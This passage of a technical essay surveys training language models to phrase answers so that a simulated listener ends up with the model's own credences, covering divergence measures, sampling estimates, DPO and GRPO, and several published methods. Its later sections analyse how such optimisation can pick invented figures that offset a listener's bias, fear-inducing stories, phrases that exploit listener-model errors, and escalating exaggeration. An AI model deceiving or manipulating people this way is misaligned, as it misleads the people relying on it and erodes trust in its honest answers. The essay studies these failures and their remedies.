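|---|---|---|---|
| The listener misses a real possibility | An owner stops watching for a crack | Forward KL | The listener's lapse probability |
| The listener believes something false | An owner evacuates the building over an imaginary gas leak | Reverse KL | The model's smallest credences |
| The listener's number is far off | A host prepares food for no guests when seven are coming | Wasserstein distance or ranked probability score | The distances between outcomes |

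The third column is only a default. A rare but dangerous possibility also needs a larger weight, whichever direction of KL the designers choose.

If both kinds of mistake matter and nobody can measure the small probabilities well, Hellinger distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence is a reasonable compromise, since one uncertain zero can't determine the result under either. For the machine part, both narrowly select "probably". The Hellinger distances are 0.100 for "probably" and 0.104 for "almost certainly".

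Squared error and total variation suit cases where a few percentage points matter equally at any level of confidence. They are a poor choice when the candidates are mostly flat statements, because they commit at relatively low credence. If the only alternative is to say "I don't know", a system using squared error makes the listener certain whenever its own credence is above 75%, which may surprise a designer who expects squared error to be the cautious, neutral option.

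## Scoring candidate answers and training on the score

Once the designers have fixed the outcomes and chosen a divergence, picking an answer is mostly arithmetic. They can score candidate answers to each new question, or use the scores to train a model to give low-scoring answers directly. Several published methods resemble this kind of training, differing mainly in whether they steer the listener towards the model's own belief or towards the correct answer.

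### The procedure for one question

For the noisy machine, where the cause may be the bearing, belt, gearbox or motor, designers could proceed as follows:

1. Sample 16 candidate answers from the model. The prompt should ask for different degrees of hedging, because the models that Eikema and colleagues tested tended to sound certain when given an ordinary prompt.
2. Ask the model the question 50 more times, and have a second model assign each answer to one of the four causes. The shares are the model's credences.
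3. Give the listener model the owner's starting credences and one candidate, and ask for the owner's new credence in each cause. Repeat this for every candidate.
4. Calculate the divergence between the two sets of credences for each candidate, and add any penalty for length.
5. Send the owner the candidate with the lowest total.

This takes 132 model calls: 16 for the candidates, 50 for the sampled answers, 50 to sort them and 16 for the listener. About three-quarters of the calls are for estimating the credences, which are the same for every candidate, so doubling the number of candidates adds only 32 calls. Averaging over three kinds of listener instead of one also adds 32. If the designers can read the credences from token probabilities in one call, the total drops to 33.

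### Estimating each direction from samples

With four possible causes, both directions of KL are short sums. But nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, such as who directed a film, so designers have to estimate the divergence from samples. For forward KL, the samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come from the model:

$$D(m\,\|\,l_a) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log m(x_i)-\log l_a(x_i)\big]$$

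For reverse KL, they come from the listener after answer $a$:

$$D(l_a\,\|\,m) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log l_a(x_i)-\log m(x_i)\big]$$

Forward KL is much easier to estimate. To rank the candidates, designers don't need to calculate the model's own credences, only the listener's probability for each sampled outcome, and they can use the same samples for every candidate. In the noisy machine example, the listener's average surprisal at the 50 sampled answers is 0.94 nats after the sentence that ranks the bearing first and the belt second, and 1.23 nats after "it is the bearing or the belt", so the ranked sentence scores better.

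Reverse KL has no term that can be dropped, and each candidate needs its own samples from the listener. Sixteen candidates with 50 samples each would take 800 listener answers. The designers would also need the model's probability for every answer the listener gave. If one simulated owner blames a loose bolt and none of the model's 50 answers mentions bolts, the estimate is infinite or depends on a guess. Forward KL is also easier to check on people, because a real person can say how likely the bearing is but can't give 50 independent answers to the same question.

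Scoring the candidates on the same samples makes the comparison more precise. For the machine part, the forward scores of "probably" and "almost certainly" differ by 0.016 nats. With 50 shared samples, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.089, versus 0.159 with 50 separate samples for each sentence. The designers would still need about 6,000 shared samples to reduce the error to half the difference. Small gaps between sampled scores are therefore mostly noise, which matters when those gaps are used for training.

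### From a score to a training signal

Training a model on the scores moves most of the computation out of everyday use. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* that a gradient can't pass through text, so the designers can't use ordinary gradient descent on the divergence. A sentence is a series of separate word choices, and a word can't be shifted slightly toward "probably". The designers have to score finished sentences and then make the better ones more likely.

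One way to train on the score is to build preference pairs. For each question, the designers sample several answers, score them, and mark the lower-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Sixteen answers give 120 pairs, but each pair records only which answer was better, not by how much. It makes sense to drop pairs whose scores differ by less than the sampling error.

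The other way is reinforcement learning, with minus the score as the reward. Several of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the group for the machine part is "probably", "almost certainly" and silence, the values are 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41, so the model mostly learns not to stay silent. If the group contains only the first two, the values are 1 and −1, although the sentences score almost the same. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a difference of 0.016 nats pushes the model towards one sentence as strongly as a large difference would, and sampling error can determine which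 sentence that is.

Designers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, to keep its wording normal. This penalty is often a KL divergence too, but it compares two models' probabilities of producing a sentence and does not involve the listener's beliefs.

### Why the target has to stay fixed

The belief-matching score depends on both the model's credences and the listener's, so a change in either can lower it. Suppose the model has credence 0.9 that a part is sound, and its best available sentence leaves the owner at 0.8. If training moves the model's credence to 0.8, the same sentence scores zero, the best possible score, although the owner has learned nothing more and the model now makes worse use of the inspection data. In the extreme case, a model could give every yes-or-no question a credence of 0.5, tell undecided listeners "I don't know", and score zero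 every time.

The risk is most obvious if the target is a percentage that the model states along with its answer, because training then reinforces whatever percentage fits the answer. Reading the credences from separate samples prevents training from reinforcing them directly. However, the same weights produce both the answers and the credences, so training on the answers can accidentally shift the credences. If the designers then measure the credences again and use them as the new target, the shift becomes permanent.

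The remedy is to save a copy of the model before training, calculate the copy's credences once and store them. Cao and Xie sample their target outcomes once from a frozen model and reuse them throughout training, which also saves computing time.

The model's beliefs may still drift away from the stored credences during training, even though the target is frozen. Eikema and colleagues tested for this after training a model to hedge. They sampled 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the trained one, grouped all 40 by meaning while ignoring the hedges, and measured the total variation between the two sets. Even two sets from the same model differ by chance. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two sets of 20 differ by about 0.07 on average. They therefore compared the original model with itself as a baseline, and found that training had added little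 to the difference. One version of their training shifted the answers less than a change of prompt did.

### Methods that aim at the model's own belief

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, measure how well a piece of text conveys all the answers a model might give. Their metric, SelfReflect, starts with 50 sampled answers to a question. They then sample another 50 and hide one word at a time. A judge model predicts each hidden word twice, once given the text being scored and once given the first 50 answers. Under mild conditions, the two predictions agree for every hidden word exactly when the text carries the same information as the answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

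The judge that has read the text corresponds to the listener, and the judge that has read the 50 answers corresponds to the model. The outcomes are hidden words instead of answers, and the measure is the Wasserstein distance instead of KL. When the judge predicts a single word each time, the formula only tests whether the two words are equal, so it seems to treat any two different words as equally far apart. That would make it the same as total variation.

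SelfReflect gave a faithful summary a better score than one with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and a better score than one that left out some possibilities in 94.2%. A language model asked to rate the summaries favored the faithful one over the incomplete one in only 48% of cases. The distinction that matters most for hedging is between a summary that says which answer is most likely and one that just joins the answers with "or". SelfReflect gave the first a better score in only 74% of cases.

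On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could calculate the true distance, SelfReflect's ranking of summaries correlated with the true ranking at 0.66 on individual questions and at 1.00 when averaged over a thousand questions. The averaged result is good enough for comparing methods, but a system that has to choose one sentence for one owner needs reliable scores on individual questions. Scoring takes a moderate amount of computing, with 1,000 questions taking 67 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.

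By this metric, models are also poor at describing their own range of answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the single most likely answer scored 91 (in thousandths, lower is better), a summary written on request scored 94, and a summary written after reasoning scored 96. The score improved to 84 when the model sampled 20 answers first and then summarised them. So in belief matching, the prompt that generates the candidates should probably include the 50 answers sampled for the credences. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that pasting all 50 answers together would probably get an excellent score without being a useful summary, so they recommend reporting length as well.

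Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and estimated the confidence in each answer from how consistent it was with the others. They used a table to convert the confidence into one of nine hedges, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. Another model added the hedge to the sentence, and they trained the original model to imitate the results. Generating the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single H100 processor.

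Training raised a 13-billion-parameter model's cMFG, the earlier measure of how well wording matches sampled confidence, from 0.52 to 0.78. Without this training, asking the model to express its uncertainty gave only 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77), and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

The target is the model's own belief, frozen before training, and the researchers didn't need to know the correct answers. But the method's only stand-in for a listener is the fixed table, and it hedges whatever answer the model sampled instead of searching for a better one. On the hard test questions, 54% of the trained model's answers said that something was "impossible" or "almost impossible". "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed it" may be perfectly faithful to the model's belief, but it tells a person who wants to know who directed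 the film very little. The method doesn't penalise that answer because it measures one claim at a time, whereas a divergence over all the plausible directors would penalise it.

Cao and Xie's method is probably the closest to training on forward KL. A model that reasons at length loses accuracy as its text grows, so they periodically replace the older reasoning with a short summary by a second model. To train this summariser, they let the frozen reasoning model continue from its full notes eight times. They calculate how probable the same continuations would be if the reasoning model had seen only the summary and the last few words. The average difference in log probability estimates minus the forward KL. Here $m$ is the model with its full notes, and the listener is the same model with the summary.

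In practice, the plain estimate favoured summaries that copied the end of the notes, since the next few words depend mostly on the last few. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to words that such copying predicted badly. Weights alone would make the score improper, as in the earlier machine-part example, so they also capped each difference at zero, which means a summary gets no credit for making a word more probable than the full notes do. The cap seems to fix the problem. With the earlier weights of 1 and 9, silence scored better than an exact statement of the model's credence. With a cap, the exact statement scores zero and silence scores 0.529 (lower is better).

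With 32,000 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on 220 competition mathematics problems rose from 40.4% without summaries to 45.0% with an untrained summariser and 46.5% with the trained one. Most of that gain came from shortening the text. On three kinds of puzzle, training the summariser added 3 to 12 points. The training did not use correct answers. The method differs from belief matching mainly in its listener, which is the same model with part of its notes missing. This listener already shares the model's knowledge and vocabulary, so conveying a belief to it is much easier than conveying one to the owner of a machine. Cao and Xie also cite REMORY, a concurrent method that uses the same KL criterion but trains numerical vectors that people cannot read.

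*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses different models as listeners. A speaker model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models continue each piece until they reach their own answers. The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

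Training on this reward alone made the two speakers acknowledge a user's hint about 4 percentage points more often when it had changed their answer, but their accuracy fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points. Adding a bonus for correct answers to the same reward gave worse results than handling the two goals separately, so the researchers trained for correctness in a second stage that adjusts only the final answer. After this stage, one of the speakers was above its starting values on both measures, by 2.5 points for acknowledging hints and 1.8 for accuracy.

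The target is the speaker's own conclusion, which can change during training. The speaker can therefore score higher by switching to an answer that listeners reach more easily. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, although the researchers didn't test it. The reward also counts matching answers and ignores degrees of belief, which favours making the listener certain. For example, if the speaker would say "sound" 90% of the time, a listener who always says "sound" agrees with it 90% of the time, while a listener who says it 90% of the time agrees only 82% of the time.

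### Methods that aim at the correct answer

Two papers from 2024 introduced much of this machinery, with the truth as the target. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and asked a simulated listener how likely it was to accept each one. They hid the answer itself, so that the listener had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. They then ranked the results:

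- The best results were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that the listener rejected, which counted equally.
- A right answer that the listener rejected came next.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepted was the worst.

This produced about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO. In a test, people accepted the trained model's wrong answers 47% less often and its right answers about as often as before. The model also learned to say "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong. In the published version of the paper, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues add that this raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) but somewhat lowered recall (the share of right answers that listeners accept).

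LACIE treats acceptance as yes or no, with a cut-off at a probability of 0.66. A listener at 0.67 and one at 0.99 count the same, so the pairs contain little information about how strongly to hedge. Designers could keep the rest of the method and build the pairs from belief-matching scores instead.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer reward. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the reader's probability for the correct answer $y$, written $\log l_a(y)$ here. For a single question, the reward is highest when the reader is certain of the correct answer. But the reward is proper, so if the model is right on 70% of the questions that look alike to it, it does best on average when readers assign its answer a probability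 of 0.7.

To turn this reward into forward KL matching, the designers would only need to sample $y$ from the frozen model's credences instead of taking it from an answer key. The average reward would then be the listener's expected logarithmic score, which ranks answers exactly as forward KL does.

The first stage of Band and colleagues' training already uses the model's own beliefs as the target. They sample many paragraphs from the model, have another model summarise them with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appears, and train the original model to write such summaries. The reinforcement learning then corrects the confidences against the truth. Readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the resulting model's answers than with those of models trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated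 readers on science and medical questions. In both 2024 papers, the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so neither paper includes the prior that belief matching needs.

Later work applies listener rewards to other tasks. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to reason about which of two images people would prefer. A frozen listener read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the right image, and part of the model's reward was the amount by which that probability exceeded 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed on one standard test (67.2% to 67.4%) but rose from 72% to 76% on newer images. The listener part of the reward isn't proper, because it grows linearly with the probability. A model that thinks one image has a 70% chance of being preferred does best by making the listener certain of it.

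### What the target changes when nobody can check

| Method | What it brings the listener or wording towards | Does training need correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| SelfReflect (Kirchhof and colleagues) | The model's range of sampled answers | No (it only measures) |
| Hedging from samples (Eikema and colleagues) | The model's confidence in one claim | No |
| Summaries for a reasoning model (Cao and Xie) | The model's predictions with full notes | No |
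| Several listeners (Sivakumaran and colleagues) | The model's own final answer | Only in the second stage |
| LACIE (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | Acceptance of right answers only | Yes |
| Linguistic calibration (Band and colleagues) | The correct answer | Yes |
| Image preferences (Gambashidze and colleagues) | The image that people preferred | Yes, as human votes |

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a large group of claims, and 70% of them are true. Training on the correct answers, as Band and colleagues do, teaches the model to give listeners a credence of about 0.7 in each claim, while belief matching teaches it to give them 0.9. If an answer key exists, training on the correct answers is clearly better for the listener.

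Without an answer key, the first kind of training provides no reward. Designers can train on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over. The 2024 papers give some support for this, though only on other questions that somebody could check. If the designers use human judges as the key, and the judges would approve 95% of the claims, the same reward moves listeners towards 0.95. Belief matching still moves them towards the model's own 0.9, because it involves no judge. It can therefore use questions that nobody can answer, provided that the 0.9 doesn't come from training on approval.

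Designers can combine the two targets by correcting the model's credences on questions with known answers and then using belief matching on the rest. The correction might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, but unlike a reward based on judges, it doesn't teach the model to predict what people will approve.

### Signs that training is going wrong

A falling average score doesn't show that listeners are better informed. The following signs are worth watching for during training.

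| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every answer is hedged | The target credences are too low, or the listener model takes flat statements too literally | Questions on which all the model's samples agree |
| The same few phrases appear everywhere | The training examples contain few hedges, or one phrase scores well at many levels of credence | Whether the phrase changes with the frozen credence |
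| Accuracy falls | The target is moving, or training on wording has changed the answers | The answers before and after training, ignoring the hedges |
| Answers keep getting longer | The score rewards extra detail and has no cost for it | Length alongside the score |
| The score improves only with the training listener | The answers exploit that listener's mistakes | Other listener models, and people |

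Constant hedging can score well on calibration error, because a model that always expresses the same confidence can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the frozen credence is 0.95 for half the claims and 0.25 for the other half, and every answer leaves listeners at 0.6. If the model is right 60% of the time, the calibration error is zero, but the average forward KL is 0.29 nats. Reasoning can also cause overhedging. When Kirchhof and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B to think before summarising its answers, it offered several possibilities on 36% of questions even though its sampled answers all agreed.

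Counting errors for each stock phrase can reveal problems that the average score hides. After Eikema and colleagues' training, "very likely" appeared in 7.5% of all answers but in 27% of those that had become less faithful than the original model's. They also tried a different set of hedges, which raised cMFG slightly, to 0.80, but they had updated the judge's instructions to match. People receive no such instructions, so a good score from the judge doesn't show that people will read the new hedges correctly.

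A penalty for length can be too strong. Cao and Xie subtract a fixed amount from the reward when a summary reaches its maximum length. When they trained a summariser on this penalty alone, half its summaries were shorter than about 140 tokens, and accuracy on one set of mathematics problems was 48.1%, compared with 59.3% for the full reward. The penalty should be small enough that the ranking of answers of reasonable length still depends on the divergence.

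Designers need to keep at least one listener model out of training so they can check whether a score depends on one listener. Sivakumaran and colleagues found smaller gains when they did not train with several different listeners, which suggests that variety also helps during training. But similar models may share mistakes, so if a score improves with every simulated listener but not with people, designers should rely on the results from people.

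## When the best-scoring answer is false or manipulative

The belief-matching score depends only on what the listener is predicted to believe after hearing an answer, so a system that searches many candidates can find one that scores very well but that no honest adviser would give.

### Three bad winners

Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the machine part is cracked, and the owner is an optimist who treats small risks as even smaller. If the system says "there is a 10% chance of a crack," the owner ends up believing the chance is 2%, for a forward KL of 0.084. If it says "three in ten parts of this age crack," the owner ends up at 10%, for a forward KL of zero. The second answer scores better even though the system made up the figure, because the owner's bias cancels the error.

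An answer can also score best by frightening the listener. Suppose the model has found marks on the part and gives a probability of 0.6 to it failing. Describing the marks brings the owner only to 0.3, which scores 0.192. A story about someone who lost a hand in a similar machine brings the owner to exactly 0.6 and scores zero. The story may be true, but it gives the owner no information about this part. If a mechanic later finds that the marks are harmless scratches, an owner who heard about the marks knows what to conclude, but one who heard only the story can't connect the finding to their fear.

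Other sentences get the best score only because the listener model is wrong. Suppose the simulated owner moves to 0.9 whenever an answer contains the phrase "certified reading", while real owners ignore the phrase and stay at 0.5. If the model's credence is 0.9, the predicted score is zero and the real one is 0.368. *Deep Honesty*, an anonymous essay on candour, compares this mistake to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the object's value. Suppose every candidate really scores 0.050, and the listener model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.010. The best of 16 candidates then has a predicted score of about 0.032 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.018, although neither is any better than the rest. A larger search therefore needs a more accurate listener model.

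If the listener is another AI, answers could also carry information in ways a human reader would not understand. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this possibility.

### Inaccurate answers that leave accurate impressions

Armstrong asked whether an AI should give people inaccurate information to correct for their biases, and the invented figure is an example. He also asked how anyone would measure the accuracy of the resulting impression. The argument for using the invented figure is that it gives the optimistic owner a more accurate view of the risk. After hearing the true figure, the owner would still take the risk less seriously than the evidence warrants, and the invented figure corrects for that.

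Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried a mild version of this. People answered questions with two options, such as which city a photograph showed, then saw advice with a confidence level and could change their answer. The researchers first fitted a model of how people respond to advice. They then used it to find the distortion of the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. If $A$ is the log odds of the original confidence, the displayed confidence is

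$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

The formula changes the confidence shown with the advice but never the option recommended. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%.

On two of the tasks, UK participants who saw the distorted confidence were 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and the researchers told people it was about 80% accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they say the method is not ready for practical use. They also assumed that people would not adapt to the distortion.

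In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave people advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's average confidence was calibrated (70%), 7.2 points when it was overconfident (80%) and 6.5 points when it was underconfident (60%). Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

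The quality of the advice may explain much of the difference. In the 2022 study, people were right about 64% of the time on the art questions before seeing any advice, and the advice was right 90% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more often was likely to help. Li and colleagues' participants averaged 65% without help, and the advice they received was only slightly better. If so, exaggeration helps people who would otherwise ignore good advice, and a system would need evidence that its advice is much better than the listener's judgement before exaggerating. For questions that nobody can check, there is no track record to provide that evidence.

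Altering the confidence an AI displays can also have side effects. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the AI's displayed confidence changed people's confidence in themselves without making them more accurate. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that deliberately shaping people's self-confidence could improve joint decisions, but its scenario analysis assumes perfect control over that confidence, which the paper itself describes as unrealistic.

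There may also be a truthful way to get some of the benefit. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theoretical explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez of why calibrated confidence has not always helped people, which is that the listener may know something the AI doesn't. Suppose 70% of the parts with a certain inspection reading are sound. Owners who have heard their machine running feel confident about half of these parts, and 90% of that half are sound, compared with 50% of the other half. The 70% figure is calibrated but wrong for both kinds of owner. The remedy is to ask how confident the owner is and give the figure that is accurate for owners at that level, in this case 90% or 50%. The system can explain to the owner why it changed the number.

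### When listeners learn the policy

The main argument against useful falsehoods is that people may find out about them. *Deep Honesty* argues that when speakers choose true statements for their effect, listeners have to work out what the speaker really believes. This is harder if the speaker may also choose false statements. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out that people who can't tell an AI's truths from its falsehoods must disbelieve both to protect themselves. One invented figure can therefore make people doubt the system's honest answers too.

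Li and colleagues saw something like this in a second experiment. They told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About 74% then recognised the overconfidence. They followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often and trusted the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy hadn't changed. The warning didn't undo the harm, as people's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for those who got the same support with a calibrated AI.

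As with the half-weight owner, a belief-matching system would respond to distrust by exaggerating more, and this can escalate. Suppose it is 90% confident that the part is sound (odds of 9 to 1), and the owner divides any stated odds by 2.25. Saying "90%" would leave the owner at 80%, so the system says "95.3%", which leaves the owner at 90%. If the owner then hears that the system exaggerates, and divides the odds by 2.25 a second time, the system has to say "97.9%". Two more rounds raise this to 99.0% and then 99.6%. By then, the system would state 99% confidence as 99.96%. An owner who rounds to whole percentages would hear both 99.6% and 99.96% as 100%, and so couldn't tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

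This escalation isn't inevitable. An owner who learns from experience that parts described as "95.3%" are sound 90% of the time has no reason to discount further, because the phrase has simply come to mean 90%. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn such translations. They showed 200 participants an AI's stated confidence and asked them to judge whether it was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Their model of the learning is a straight line in log odds:

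$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence, $v$ is the accuracy that the person expects, $b$ is the person's baseline trust, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. People adjusted both numbers as they learned. They had much more difficulty when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy then rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

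These participants got immediate feedback and faced the same distortion throughout. Someone who asks an AI a question that nobody can check gets no feedback, and a system that adjusts its exaggeration to each listener gives people no fixed pattern to learn. If listeners do learn to correct for the exaggeration, it informs them no better than plain speech would, and it still misleads every newcomer.

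*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proposes a condition under which a sender may choose predictions for their effect and still be credible. The predictions must be right on average across all the cases where they lead a receiver to take the same action. If the predictions that lead owners to keep running their machines average 95%, then 95% of those parts must be sound. The condition rules out systematically calling 90% "95.3%", but it would allow the system to say "90%" about equal numbers of parts at 85% and 95%, if owners act the same way on both. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a similar sender and uses expected calibration error to measure how far its predictions are from perfect calibration. Both approaches need outcomes to compare with the predictions, so they are of little help on questions that nobody can check.

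### Allowing only answers the model believes

The most direct remedy is to remove the false candidates before scoring. Let $B(a)$ be the model's credence that answer $a$ is true, and $\tau$ a threshold such as 0.95. The system then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a\,:\,B(a)\,\ge\,\tau} D(m\,\|\,l_a)$$

which is the lowest-scoring answer among those the model believes. "The part is sound" fails if the model gives it 0.9, and so does the invented figure of three in ten. If an answer states a probability, that number has to equal the model's own credence. With only the plain 10% figure left, the optimistic owner ends at 2%, and the score is 0.084 instead of zero. Designers can often recover most of this loss by adding true candidates. If "out of ten machines with readings like yours, about one has a crack" brought the owner to 7%, it would score 0.006.

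Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a weaker form of this rule on people. Participants picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In one experiment the model was free to lie, and in another it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

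| | Free to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Share of claims rated false when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |

Another AI with access to the web checked the claims. It also rated 91% of the participants' theories false, so the instruction removed most of the misleading side's persuasive power and very little of the accurate side's. Participants' opinions of the conversations would not have revealed the problem. When the model was free to lie, participants who heard it argue for the theory rated its arguments stronger, and said they learned more new information, than those who heard it argue against the theory. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, average belief in the theory fell to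 3.2 points below its starting level. The correction itself argued against the theory, so lost trust may explain little of that fall.

The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a truth rule has limits. Some false claims got through, but a speaker can also mislead with true statements, as in the earlier example of the treatment that lowers cancer incidence but doesn't help patients live longer. The frightening story also passes the rule if it happened. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the AI a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its statement misleading. This should catch many omissions if the AI answers truthfully.

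The rule also relies on the model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues warn that if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. In belief matching, designers can partly prevent this by taking $B(a)$ from the frozen copy of the model that supplies the target credences, but this doesn't help if the copy was already wrong.

Evans and colleagues would prefer to penalise "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a current AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They base this standard on what the system said rather than on its effects, because effects are hard to trace and deceived people may never notice the harm. Applying the standard requires someone outside the system who can assess the statement. Where no one can, a filter based on the model's own beliefs is probably the best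 substitute.

### Trying the answer on other listeners

Designers can also require an answer to work for more than one kind of listener. The table shows the forward KL of the two sentences about the crack for three owners. The third owner starts at 50% and ignores both sentences because she knows that the system may invent figures.

| Owner | "There is a 10% chance of a crack" | "Three in ten parts of this age crack" |
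|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.084 | 0 |
| Takes figures at face value | 0 | 0.116 |
| Knows that the system may invent figures | 0.368 | 0.368 |

If optimists and face-value owners are equally common, the true sentence scores better on average, with 0.042 against 0.058 for the invented figure (lower is better). But the invented figure scores better if more than about 58% of owners are optimists, so averaging over listeners doesn't exclude a falsehood that corrects a common bias. Judging each sentence by its worst score is stricter. For these two kinds of owner, the worst score is 0.084 for the true sentence and 0.116 for the invented one, so the true sentence is chosen.

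In the last row, the owner knows the objective, so their response depends on the system's whole policy for choosing answers and not just on one sentence. They ignore even the accurate 10% figure because the same system might have said anything. If they also know that the system may state only its real credence, the figure becomes believable again. A truth rule and an informed listener therefore work better together than either does alone.

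However, a simulated listener that knows exactly which sentence the system would choose at each credence can work out from the frightening story that the model's credence must be 0.6. The story then scores zero, the best possible score, even though it still gives no reason to expect a failure. The simulated listener should therefore know that the system chooses answers by their effect, but not which answer it would choose at each credence. Designers can run the same test on people by explaining the objective to half the participants in a survey and comparing their beliefs with those of the other half.

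### Rewarding evidence the listener can inspect

Designers could also let the listener examine the evidence behind an answer, ask for the listener's credences again, and score only those. Once the owner learns that the story about the lost hand involved a different machine, the fear might fade and the owner's credence might drop to 0.3, for a score of 0.192. A photograph of the marks, with a short explanation of why such marks often spread, might leave the owner's credence at 0.55, for a score of 0.005.

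Evidence also lets listeners use their own knowledge. The owner may recognise the marks in the photograph as damage from an old repair, which they could not do from a percentage alone. *Deep Honesty* makes a similar argument for explaining what one believes instead of trying to produce a particular reaction.

Someone has to select the evidence, and a system can mislead by showing three photographs of marks and leaving out seven of clean metal. Designers could require it to include the strongest evidence against its conclusion, or have a second system search the same data for what the first left out. Many people also can't interpret the evidence, which is often why they asked an AI. They might accept a technical chart because it looks authoritative, and the chart would then score well for the same reason the story did.

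### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong's proposal was to test what the person can do with the answer. An early version used a person to carry information between two AIs. The first AI explained something to the person, the second asked the person a question, and both earned a reward if the person's answer was right. The danger was that the second AI might extract the information without the person understanding any of it. Armstrong therefore limited its role to wording the question, and the exam works as follows:

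1. Both AIs start with the same prior beliefs about a subject. The designers compile a very large set of yes-or-no questions whose answers are close to 50–50 under that prior.
2. For every question, the set also includes its negation, so half the answers are always "yes" and half "no".
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its beliefs, and explains them to the person without knowing which question will come up.
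4. The designers draw a question at random. The second AI, which has not seen the new evidence, puts the question into words the person can understand.
5. The person answers "yes" or "no", and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

If the person sits the exam only at random, say after one in a thousand conversations, the first AI still has to prepare them properly every time. Someone who always answers "no" gets only half the questions right, and nobody can memorise the answers to billions of questions, so the most practical way to do well is to understand the subject.

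The exam would catch many of the false or manipulative answers that scored best above. An owner who has heard only the frightening story can't say where the marks are or whether they are likely to spread. An owner who believes the invented figure may correctly judge the risk for this part but will get questions about other parts wrong. But a false sentence still raises the expected reward if it corrects more answers than it spoils. And a yes-or-no exam can't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.99, so an exam used for belief matching would need to ask for probabilities instead.

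Readers' most serious objection to the proposal was that nobody had said how to choose the questions. If a mechanical procedure generates them, most will probably concern differences that don't matter to people. Someone could then fail the questions despite understanding the important points, or pass without understanding them. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. Someone suggested having a third AI look for questions that the first AI can answer but the person can't, but admitted that the questions might just be too hard.

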